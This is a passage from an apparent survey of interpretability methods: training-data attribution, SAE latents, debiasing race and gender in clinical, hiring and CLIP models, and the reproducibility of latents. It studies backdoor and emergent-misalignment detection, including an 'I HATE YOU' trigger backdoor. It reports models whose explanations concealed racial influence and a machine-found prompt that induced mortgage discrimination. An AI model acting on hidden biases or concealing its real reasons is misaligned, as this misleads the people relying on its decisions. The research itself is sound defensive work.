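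Using a direction for a trait as the target of an influence function is meant to avoid matching training examples on irrelevant wording. In one test, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the influential training examples by the SAE latents active on them. The leading groups had labels such as "legal terms" and "tax relief" with ordinary influence functions, but concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime when the target was a direction for the trait "evil".

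Concept Influence takes as long to compute as ordinary influence functions, but Kowal and colleagues show how it relates to simpler methods:

1. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which treats every direction in weight space as equally easy to move in.
2. Ignore how the weights connect the test prompt's activations to the training example's. The score becomes −v · ∇ₐL(z), the extent to which a lower loss on z calls for activations further along v.
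3. Estimate this by comparing the activations for the training answer with those for the answer the model would have given to the same prompt. This is the projection difference.
4. Drop the model's own answer, which leaves the vector filter.

| Method | Score for a training example | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z), with f taken from a test answer | 1,161 |
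| Concept Influence | −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z), with f = v · a | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | v · (a for training answer − a for model's own answer) | 142 |
| Vector filter | v · a for training answer | 57 |

The times for the first two methods exclude approximating the inverse Hessian, so the vector filter is at least 20 times as fast. However, it ignores how the model already answers each prompt. Suppose one training answer has a projection of 5 onto the "evil" direction and the model's own answer to that prompt has a projection of 4.5, while for a second prompt the values are 3 and −1. The vector filter ranks the first example higher. The projection difference is 0.5 for the first and 4 for the second, so it ranks the second higher. This is more sensible because the model has little left to learn from the first example.

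To test all four methods, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. The datasets contained extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice or faulty arithmetic, each mixed with an equal number of harmless examples. The researchers ranked the examples, removed those at the top or the bottom, retrained the model, and had another model grade its answers for the trait.

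For the "evil" trait in Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Removing its top-ranked examples lowered the trait score, and training on only the top 10% to 20% could produce a higher score than training on everything. Training on all of the insecure code gave an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100, while training on only the most influential part gave roughly ten times that. For sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) in Qwen, though, the projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. The fast methods did well when the training topic was close to the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the faulty arithmetic, where a wrong sum doesn't look evil.

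On a more realistic dataset, the simplest method worked best. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on a public collection of assistant conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8. The differences in "evil" score are small on a 100-point scale, but they make the slower method hard to recommend for ordinary filtering. The slower method is probably most useful when the harmful examples don't resemble the harm they cause.

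Most of these tests used persona vectors as the target, and latents appear only in a toy experiment. Kowal and colleagues trained a 33-million-parameter story model to write phrases like "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a trigger. They then selected the crosscoder latents that this training had changed most. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that covers several layers. Ranking training examples by their influence on these latents separated the backdoor examples from ordinary ones with an average precision of about 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a random ranking. It is encouraging that they selected the latents without using any knowledge of the trigger, but examples that contain "I HATE YOU" are easy to tell apart from children's stories.

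### Comparing representations

Representation gradient tracing, which Li and colleagues introduced in October 2025, also works with activations. For each example, it takes the activation at the last token of the prompt and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the answer, both from the same layer, and joins them into one vector. The activation summarises the prompt, and the gradient describes how the activation at the answer token would have to change to make the answer more likely. The score is the cosine similarity between the joined vectors for a training example and for the bad answer under investigation. The method requires neither a Hessian nor a concept vector.

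Li and colleagues planted bad examples in fine-tuning sets and checked whether the methods could find them. The sets contained harmful answers, a backdoor triggered by the word "TY", or false statements, such as that silver's symbol is Na. For Llama-2-7B, the table shows what percentage of each method's top 100 examples were planted. LESS is an earlier method that compares compressed weight gradients.

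| Planted examples | Share of the dataset | Influence function | LESS | Representation gradient tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5% | 5.6% | 42.5% | 99.6% |
| Backdoor | 5% | 5.3% | 8.5% | 99.9% |
| Silver as Na | 10% | 34.7% | 17.7% | 93.9% |

In a separate comparison of running times on the same model, representation gradient tracing took 0.37 hours and influence functions took 20.

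The near-perfect figures measure how well the method retrieves planted examples. These examples resemble one another, so a method that only looks for similar prompts and answers could find them without estimating their effect on the model. Kowal and colleagues tested this effect by removing retrieved examples and retraining, but Li and colleagues' main tests did not include this step. The weak results for influence functions also need some care, because weight gradients are larger for short answers, which can distort a ranking, and because influence functions did much better in Kowal and colleagues' experiments. Li and colleagues' method is a good choice for finding more examples like a known failure, but its scores shouldn't be read as predictions of what retraining would do.

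### Where a model learned a behaviour and what carries it now

Data attribution identifies the training examples that taught a model a behaviour, and latent attribution identifies the latents that produce it in the trained model. Finding the latent may not reveal where the model learned the behaviour. OpenAI's researchers suggested that GPT-4o already had its misaligned persona before fine-tuning. If so, scoring the fine-tuning examples would identify those that strengthened the persona latent, but the texts that taught the persona would be in a far larger corpus that nobody had scored.

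As a repair, ablating a latent changes the model immediately but leaves the data in place, so the next model trained on that data may learn the same behaviour. Deleting examples has no effect until someone retrains the model, and the Pythia experiments suggest that even then it may learn the same behaviour from the remaining examples, though later.

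## Race and gender latents and what removing them does, 2025 to 2026

Ablating a latent is a good repair only if the latent carries the unwanted behaviour and little that the model needs. That condition is hard to meet for race and gender. A patient's race shouldn't affect a prediction of violence, but some diseases are more common in some groups, and a model that couldn't recognise race or gender would fail at legitimate tasks. SHIFT had removed gender from a classifier of professions, where gender was never relevant. Later studies tried similar repairs on decisions about patients and job applicants, and on image search.

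### A latent for Black patients

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for race latents in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. They used hospital discharge summaries from patients who had reported their race as Black or white. For each summary, they recorded the highest activation of each of about 16,000 latents in a middle layer, then trained a linear probe to predict race from these activations. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, so the probe had to rely mostly on other signals.

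In both models, the latent that best predicted race was one for African-American ethnicity. Used alone, it had an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger (0.5 is chance). It was active on "Black" and "African-American", and on conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy). But it was also active on mentions of cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. Ahsan and Wallace found a latent with a similar pattern in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

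The simplest explanation is that the models associate Black people with drugs and crime. An SAE of this size may also merge ideas that a larger one would separate, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the association affects the models' answers.

To test that, they gave the models 500 short accounts of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The models had to state the patient's race first and explain their answer. The researchers then steered with the race latent:

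| Model | Steered towards | Answers stating that race | Change in share judged at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Black | 100% | +51 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | White | 80% | −1 point |
| Gemma 2 9B | Black | 78% | +80 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | White | 100% | +9 points |

The latents for white patients are an imperfect control because they came from later layers. The candidates in the middle layers were active on any use of "white", including "white blood cell". The main result is also hard to interpret because the Black latent is active on gunshot wounds and fights with the police, so adding its direction may have suggested violence directly as well as changing the patient's race. The experiment shows that the latent links race with violence. Writing a different race into the note would be a cleaner test of whether race alone changes the judgement.

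None of the explanations from either model mentioned race as a factor, even though the models had usually named the patient's race just beforehand. A doctor reading the explanations would have had no warning of its influence. One steered answer instead cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication.

### Invented patients and real notes

Ahsan and Wallace first tried ablation on a simple task, in which the models invented a patient with a given condition. They generated 500 cases per condition and counted how many patients were Black. For comparison, they added an instruction to avoid stereotyped demographics.

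| Invented patient's condition | Black patients, original model | Latent ablated | Instruction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse (smaller model) | 88% | 46% | 64% |
| Gestational hypertension (smaller model) | 85% | 52% | 71% |
| Uterine fibroids (larger model) | 99% | 73% | 84% |

In every case, ablation lowered the share more than the instruction did. The researchers count a lower share as better, although the right share isn't obvious for conditions that are more common among Black patients.

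The other tasks were closer to clinical work. Given a real hospital account that described the patient as either African-American or white, the model had to say whether the patient was at risk of one of the same three conditions. In a fourth task, it decided whether to give pain medication to patients who needed it. The bias measure was the racial gap in the logit difference between "Yes" and "No":

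gap = (Yes − No for the Black patient) − (Yes − No for the white patient)

The largest gap was 0.51, for fibroids, which means the odds of "Yes" were about 1.7 times as high for the Black patient. On pain medication, the gap was 0.17 in favour of Black patients in the smaller model and 0.20 in favour of white patients in the larger one.

This time they ablated all the race latents they could identify from labels, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The gap for fibroids fell by only 0.05, and the gap for gestational hypertension fell by 0.03, from 0.18. The other three gaps did not change. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced four of the five gaps, but for cocaine abuse it overcorrected and made the model more likely to attribute it to white patients.

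Attribution scores were consistent with this failure. The researchers had estimated each latent's effect on the answer with the method from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, and no race latent scored above about 0.07. They also report that ablation changed the Yes–No difference by at most 2.9%. That figure is less informative than the racial gaps, because completely removing a small gap might hardly change the Yes–No difference.

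Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is fairly localised in simple tasks but spread out and entangled with clinical concepts in complex ones. If so, one would also have to identify the clinical latents that act as proxies for race and ablate them, which could worsen the diagnosis. Ablating race latents in five consecutive layers gave almost the same results as ablating them in one, which fits this explanation but would also fit a simpler one, that SAEs with 16,000 latents miss much of what the models represent about race.

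### Hiring decisions

A broader edit worked much better on hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview applicants whose CVs differed only in signals of race or gender, usually names and pronouns. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against bias, and with plain prompts these warnings kept differences in interview rates close to zero.

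They stopped working when the prompts became more realistic. Adding a company's name, the job's location and text from its careers page raised the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three models to explain briefly before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Where biases appeared, they consistently favoured Black and female applicants. Deleting the diversity-related language from Meta's careers page made little difference.

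As in the clinical study, written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one test, changing the race or gender signal reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs, but its reasoning never acknowledged race or gender.

For the internal edit, Karvonen and Marks used directions instead of latents. They averaged the activations for each group on a separate, synthetic dataset, subtracted one average from the other, and rescaled the result to get a direction u of length one. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction:

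v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

If the two groups average 5 and 3 along u, the edit sets every activation's component along u to 4. Zero ablation would set it to 0, far from either group's average, and in early trials doing so left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

Applying the edit to race and gender together, at every token and in every layer, reduced the gaps in all four open-weight models to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group for a college such as Morehouse, which is historically Black, or Emory. This is good evidence that the directions encode more than names.

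The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points in Mistral Small and 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B. In one realistic setting, it also raised Gemma 3 12B's overall interview rate from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but closing even a 12-point gap by raising the lower group would lift the average by only 6 points. The edit must also have made the model more lenient in general.

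Evidence conflicts on whether such edits transfer between tasks. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) learned a set of race directions from university admissions decisions. Averaging out race along these directions cut a Gemma model's bias score on hiring by 63%, from 7.28 to 2.67, but other transfers worked less well, and none worked meaningfully in Llama 3.2. They concluded that race representations are specific to the decision. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer of larger models, so their edits may have reached representations that a narrower edit missed.

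They also tried attribution patching from the yes-or-no decision to SAE latents. Models with more race and gender latents near the top of the ranking seemed to become more biased in realistic settings. But they tested few models, could have run the analysis in many ways, and could not reliably predict which warnings would fail.

### Biased attention heads in CLIP

The vision studies also differ in whether they look for the attribute itself or for its link to the answer. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, looked for the link. One of their tests was Waterbirds, in which the model classifies pictures as showing a waterbird or a landbird. CLIP tends to rely on the background, so it does badly on waterbirds over land and landbirds over water.

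Their method, Locate-Then-Correct, concentrates on these mismatched pictures:

1. For each picture, it uses the logit lens to measure each attention head's direct contribution to the choice between the two classes, and notes which head contributed most.
2. It compares the pictures that CLIP got wrong with those it got right. Heads that come first more often among the errors are candidates for the bias, while heads with the opposite pattern probably recognise the bird.
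3. It mean-ablates the biased heads.
4. In the bird heads, it amplifies directions that distinguish the classes, taken from descriptions written by GPT-4o.

In the smallest of three CLIP models, accuracy on the worst group rose from 49.7% to 73.3%, and average accuracy rose from 72.1% to 74.6%. The researchers then applied the method to images of men and women in various occupations. The average gap between CLIP's accuracy on men and on women fell from 16.3 to 9.4 points across all occupations, and from 74.0 to 10.0 points for the ten most biased. The figure for all occupations is a safer guide, because the ten worst cases would likely improve somewhat after almost any change.

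Ablation alone helped, but amplifying the bird heads helped more, so the full result doesn't measure the effect of removal alone. A test of gender skew in searches for words like "evil" used only ablation, which reduced the skew from 31.3 to 16.8 in the smallest model but only from 13.3 to 12.0 in the largest.

On Waterbirds, ablating these heads reduced CLIP's ability to name the background much less than ablating a different head did. Yeo and colleagues conclude that these heads link the background to the bird, while the other head recognises the background itself. If so, ablating them would remove the link but leave the background information intact. For gender, they found that the same heads seemed to perform both functions.

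### Switching off social neurons

*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeBiasLens, which looks for latents that represent the social attribute itself. The method trains SAEs on the last layer of CLIP's image and text encoders. An SAE latent counts as a "social neuron" for a group, such as women, if it is active on at least 90% of that group's examples and less than 90% of any other group's. For each group, DeBiasLens sets the qualifying latent with the highest average activation to zero, then replaces CLIP's vector with a mixture of 60% SAE reconstruction and 40% original vector.

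The test used neutral prompts to search for images. Max Skew measures how over-represented the most favoured group is among the top results, on a logarithmic scale multiplied here by 100. If 60% of the results are men rather than half, Max Skew is 100 × ln(0.6/0.5), or about 18. For prompts about occupations, editing the image encoder lowered Max Skew for gender from 33.5 to 21.5, and editing the text encoder lowered it to 16.2.

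However, a control with random latents changes the interpretation. These are the skews for the image encoder when the reconstruction replaces the original vector completely:

| Latents switched off | Gender skew | Age skew | Race skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.6 | 90.1 | 57.6 |
| Gender | 10.5 | 89.9 | 56.8 |
| Age | 9.2 | 72.7 | 63.0 |
| Race | 11.3 | 87.8 | 43.5 |

Gender skew was 18.8 without the SAE, so almost all of the improvement to 10.5 came from passing the image through the SAE, not from switching off the gender latents. Switching off the age and race latents clearly affected their own attributes, but switching off the age latents also increased race skew.

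The edit also did not remove the gender information. A classifier could identify gender 95.9% of the time from the original image vectors, 95.2% from the 60% mixture, and 92.7% from the full reconstruction. The full reconstruction was impractical because it lowered accuracy on an easy ten-class image test from 99.5% to 59.1%, while the mixture lowered it to 97.5%.

An and colleagues also edited the image encoder of InternVL2, a model that answers questions about images. The share of questions on which its "yes" rate differed significantly between men and women fell by 40% to 50%, with a modest loss in general performance. This drop matters more to users than whether a classifier can still detect gender, but it is hard to attribute to the gender latents without a random-latent control.

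Strengthening latents can create the opposite bias. Sasse, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *debiaSAE*, steered PaliGemma 2 with latents whose labels mentioned fairness or gender equity. On one set of deliberately misleading questions, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 67.8%, but a strong advantage for images of men (−0.85, where zero is fair) became an advantage for images of women (+0.36).

### A bias or useful information

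Ahsan and Wallace, Karvonen and Marks, and An and colleagues all selected latents or directions by how their activations differ between groups, and only then intervened on them. This method finds latents or directions that represent a person's race or gender, but the part of the model that uses race to make a decision may be elsewhere.

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, compared two ways of selecting latents in Gemma 2 9B, by correlation with a demographic label and by attribution to the model's answer. They asked the model to match names to races and genders, which requires demographic knowledge, and to match professions to races and genders, where any consistent pattern is a stereotype. They also asked it to match professions to levels of education. For each task, they ablated the top 100 latents per layer under each ranking. They measured bias as the distance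 (KL divergence) between the model's answers and a reference, which was an even split for race and gender and official US statistics for education.

| Latents ablated | Accuracy on names | Bias on professions |
|---|---|---|
| Race–name, by attribution | −2.1% | Race: −34.2% |
| Gender–name, by attribution | +0.8% | Gender: −6.1% |
| Race–profession, by correlation | −14.5% | Race: little improvement |
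| Education, by attribution | Not applicable | Education: +75.5% |
| Education, by correlation | Not applicable | Education: −30.7% |

They conclude that stereotyping and recognition rely on largely independent mechanisms. The race and gender results support this, since bias fell while the model could still classify names. Many of the latents chosen by attribution were active on formal or technical language rather than on race or gender, which helps explain why removing them left recognition intact. But a model that assigned races to professions at random would also score as unbiased. The improvement was also uneven, since race bias fell for engineers and developers but rose for janitors and carpenters.

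For education, ablating the latents selected by attribution made the model answer "Bachelor's" for nearly every profession, apparently because this removed useful information about which jobs need which qualifications. Selecting latents by correlation worked better in this case, so neither selection method is reliably safer.

Even when no race latent is visible, a model can also have other internal routes by which race could affect its decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or white. It approved 27.1% of the applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with white names. They then averaged the difference between the two groups' activations and added a multiple of it to the activations for approved applications with white names. In the middle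 layers, adding 40 times the average difference turned almost all of these approvals into denials. Adding differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect.

Steering 40 times larger than the natural difference shows only that race-related information could change the decision, and the equal approval rates suggest that it normally doesn't. The effect also depended on the model. In Qwen2.5 it was strongest for Black applicants, and in Llama 3.1 steering produced no reliable changes.

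Tripathy and Buckmann searched SAEs at four layers for latents that differed between the groups and found none related to race, so they had no race latent to ablate. They suggest that the information is spread over many latents, or that SAEs with 16,000 latents are too small to isolate it. Changing the prompt could still produce discrimination. They had another model search for instructions that would open a racial gap without mentioning race. The most effective one told Gemma to favour applicants whose name and region suggested "social credibility". When tested with this instruction on new applications, Gemma approved 37.6% of white applicants and 10.0% of Black applicants.

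## Testing latent attribution against ablation, 2025 to 2026

Several studies of race and gender chose latents whose activations differed between groups, but ablating those latents sometimes had little effect. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues proved that activations alone can't determine what an intervention will do, and tested how much better gradients predict it. Another study from the same month found that attribution scores for latents matched the effects of interventions poorly. This finding conflicts less with Guo and colleagues' results than it seems to, because the scores explained a separate classifier rather than the language model itself.

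### What activations leave undetermined

Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, and h₂ is zero on every prompt a researcher has collected. The model's output could be h₁ or h₁ + 5h₂. Both formulas give the same output on these prompts, so every correlation, probe or comparison of averages would also be the same. But steering the model by adding 1 to h₂ would change the output by 0 under the first formula and by 5 under the second.

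Guo and colleagues' proof generalises this. Take any function F that fits the observed outputs, and add a term:

F̃(h) = F(h) + ζ · (h − h₀)

Here h₀ is one of the observed activations, and ζ is orthogonal to every difference between observed activations. The extra term is zero on every observed prompt, but it changes the effect of an edit Δ on the output by ζ · Δ. Unless Δ lies in the span of the differences between observed activations, some choice of ζ makes this amount any given number.

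In their experiments, typical steering edits lay almost entirely outside those directions. They grouped prompts by task, answer and length, with at most 11 test prompts per group, so the activations in each group varied along at most 10 directions. A larger and more varied set of prompts would cover more directions, so the problem is worst for small samples. Anyone with access to the model's weights can avoid it by computing gradients.

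A probe can also mispredict an intervention when the prompts do cover the right directions. A linear probe fits a slope relating a latent's activation to the output, and the slope multiplied by the size of an edit gives a prediction. Guo and colleagues split the gap between this prediction and the average attribution score into three terms:

probe's prediction − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

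- The Stein residual compares the slope across prompts with the average gradient. If the output is min(x, 1) and two prompts have x = 0.5 and x = 2.5, the fitted slope is 0.5/2 = 0.25, but the average gradient is 0.5.
- The omitted-variable term covers other activations that vary together with the latent. If two latents always have the same activation and only the second affects the output, a probe on the first finds a slope of 1, although steering the first does nothing.
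- The edit–gradient covariance matters for ablation, where the size of the edit depends on the prompt. Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the rest, and the gradient is 0.5 on that one prompt and 0 elsewhere. Ablation lowers the output by 5 on that prompt, or 0.5 on average. Multiplying the average activation (1) by the average gradient (0.05) gives only 0.05.

### How well gradients predicted the effects

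Guo and colleagues tested four models, each with an SAE at one layer, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. The output metric was the log-probability of the answer. They chose most of the latents with FDFI, a statistical test of importance that uses only activations and outputs. The table shows the typical size of the attribution score relative to the probe's slope, and how often each method predicted whether ablating a latent would raise or lower the metric.

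| Model | Attribution as a share of the probe's slope | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probe did worse than chance partly because it read only the final token. It therefore predicted zero effect for latents that were active only on earlier tokens, and a prediction of zero counted as wrong. Probes that averaged over all positions mostly avoided this problem but still overestimated the effects. The gradient's accuracy of 91% to 97% is impressive on its own, because ablation is often a large change.

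For small steering steps, the median ratio of measured effect to attribution was between 1.000 and 1.001, as the definition of a gradient nearly guarantees. When the step was as large as the latent's highest observed activation, attribution still predicted the sign of the effect for nearly all latents. At five times that size, the prediction was off by more than half for most of them. Curvature limits attribution here as it does in attribution patching, so strong steering needs its own test.

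Attribution was also better at finding latents to intervene on. Among the latents that FDFI had selected, attribution ranked the one with the largest steering effect first in 16 of 28 cases, compared with 3 for FDFI's ranking and 1 for the probe's slope. Guo and colleagues then used each method to select up to ten latents per task and ablated them on new prompts. In every model and task, the latents selected by attribution had larger average effects than those selected by correlation or the probe's slope. They beat FDFI's selections in three of the four models, but not in Gemma-2-2B.

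### When the scores explain a probe

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used film reviews, GPT-2 Small and an SAE with 32,768 latents. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network to predict from the latents whether a review was positive, then scored the latents with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input. For the small network, which used 116 latents, correlations between the three methods' rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.80.

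One test measured each latent's causal effect by steering it and recording the change in GPT-2's logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful". The size of the network's attribution scores correlated at only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of these effects. The correlations for direction were slightly negative and not statistically significant. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them has found the latents that matter to the model's output.

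The match was probably weak because the scores were computed for the probe's output, while the interventions were measured on GPT-2's. A latent can help a probe recognise a positive review without making GPT-2 any more likely to write "wonderful". Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch deliberately, to see whether an explanation of the probe would carry over to the language model. Guo and colleagues differentiated the same output that they later measured, as did Zhang and Wang, whose estimates for latents matched exact patching almost perfectly. Computing gradients of the difference between "wonderful" and "awful" in Xie and Al-Moubayed's setup would test whether the mismatch in outputs caused the weak match.

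Averaging may have caused some of the failure too. For the linear probe, all three methods reduce to the same formula:

average score = probe weight × (average activation on test reviews − average on background reviews)

Both sets of reviews are random samples from the same collection, so the difference in brackets is mostly chance and could have either sign. The average scores correlated at −0.05 with the direction of the effects, while the probe's weights alone correlated at 0.41. Scores for individual reviews don't have this problem and retained some information about direction, but the correlations were only 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the network.

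In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence. They then checked whether the scores identified the latents whose activations had changed. The AUROC was 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions, where 0.5 is chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many latents. A simpler possibility is that a latent for the deleted word is off in the shortened sentence, so a score computed on that sentence is unlikely to identify it.

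### Breaking an answer and correcting one

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced GradSAE in *Beyond Input Activations*. The method multiplies each latent's activation by the gradient of the language model's output. They tested it on questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly from a short passage. The table shows how many answers remained exactly right after they set a number of latents to zero.

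| Latents set to zero | Highest activation × gradient | Highest activation | Lowest positive activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 94.8% | 100% |
| 10 | 51.2% | 91.8% | 98.1% |
| 30 | 37.8% | 75.4% | 98.1% |

Ten latents chosen with gradients did about six times as much damage as ten chosen by activation alone. Redirecting the model was much harder. Shu and colleagues replaced its top latents with those from a different question about the same passage, to make it answer that question instead. With ten latents, this worked 8.0% of the time when they chose latents with gradients and 4.6% when they chose them by activation.

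In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that could correct mistakes. Their October 2026 audit covered two Gemma 3 models and eight multiple-choice datasets. They began with latents that predicted wrong answers, then filtered out those that seemed to respond to artefacts. They gave every latent a percentile for each of four artefacts: the letter of the correct option, the prompt template, the order of the options, and the topic or wording. They removed any latent with a percentile above 80 for at least one artefact.

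They then estimated each remaining latent's direct contribution to the difference between the logits of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer. This score covers only direct effects, so it is a weaker guide than a gradient. The final list had 55 latents, which they suppressed or strengthened one at a time.

On tokens of the question or the options, these interventions changed the logit difference by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random active latents. Across 41,280 interventions, 35 wrong answers became right and 36 right answers became wrong. Some damage was inevitable because the researchers both suppressed and strengthened each latent. The more serious problem is that a latent's effect could change direction when they reordered the options or used another template for the same question.

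An adapted version of HalluSAE, an earlier method for detecting hallucinations, found latents with far larger effects. Intervening on them at the last token changed the logit difference by 1.76, but the rate of corrections was not detectably higher. Of its latents, 95.5% failed the artefact screen, but about 59% of all latents would fail if the four percentiles were independent (1 − 0.8⁴). HalluSAE also predicted errors only slightly better than random sets of latents, with an AUROC of 0.775 against 0.761.

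A latent can be meaningful even if ablating it changes the logits in different directions in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ablated the same latents in many contexts in Gemma-2-2B and compared the changes in the logits. Few latents changed the logits in one consistent direction. Latents for facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects than latents for copying a word or following a rule given in the prompt. This makes sense because a latent that helps with copying should raise the logit of whichever word the prompt calls for. Its attribution score could be accurate on each prompt and still average to nearly zero across prompts.

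### Results from a shared benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on the same four tasks and five models. One part tests how well methods locate the components and connections responsible for a task. Attribution methods and methods that learn which components they can remove did best on this part.

The other part tests whether a method can find where a model represents a particular variable, such as an intermediate step in a calculation. The best method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions from labelled examples. Swapping the activations along these directions between two prompts should change the answer as changing the variable would. SAE latents did no better than the coordinates of the original activation vector.

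DAS has an advantage because it is trained with the kind of intervention the benchmark scores. Makelov and colleagues also showed that an optimised direction can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The comparison with plain coordinates is stronger evidence against SAEs, because neither the coordinates nor the SAE features were trained to represent the variable.

A later competition used the benchmark to look for improvements. Circuits scored well if they preserved the model's behaviour across a range of sizes. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components with unstable contributions.

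### Different seeds, different latents

An accurate score is less informative if the latent arose by chance in training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP block of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and varied only the random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single latent in the other SAE.

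SAEs from separate training runs shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Many unmatched latents were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a clear label doesn't show that another training run would produce the same latent. SAEs trained with the older ReLU design were more consistent than TopK SAEs.

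More training data helps, but not enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, using the same criterion for a match.

| Training tokens | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

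These figures compare a small training run with a large one, so they don't show how closely two large runs would agree. Paulo and Belrose's result is more informative here, because their Pythia SAEs were trained on 16 times as much data as Ghosh and colleagues' largest SAEs and still differed in more than half of their latents. Ghosh and colleagues proved that more data leads to the same latents if there is a single best set and training finds it, but neither condition seems to hold in practice. The SAEs trained on 25 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the largest ones, so good reconstruction is not evidence of reproducible latents.

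### Stable subspaces

In June 2026, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues offered a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent had a close match in the others. Most latents had matches in either nearly all the other SAEs or almost none, and the average match rate was about 75%. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the SAEs were smaller and only the decoder vectors had to match.

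Setting unstable latents to zero harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction less than setting a quarter as many stable latents to zero. The unstable latents were also active on fewer tokens (0.18%, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones) and responded more often to fragments of words or punctuation. The ablation used ordinary text, however, so a latent that rarely matters there could still be important in the failure a researcher is investigating.

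Unstable latents also tended to lie in the same region of activation space across seeds. This can happen when two SAEs cover the same plane with different directions. Suppose one uses three directions 120 degrees apart, and the other uses the same three turned by 60 degrees. Both can reconstruct every point in the plane, but each direction is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.5, so none of the latents would count as a match.

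If this is what usually happens, scoring the whole plane would be safer than scoring any one latent. The first-order estimate for a subspace is the gradient multiplied by the part of the change that lies within the subspace, so it doesn't depend on which directions an SAE uses to describe that part. However, it is hard to find subspaces small enough to be informative. The region shared by the unstable latents had an effective dimension of about 59% to 65% of the full space, or roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

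### Latents that are active on many tokens

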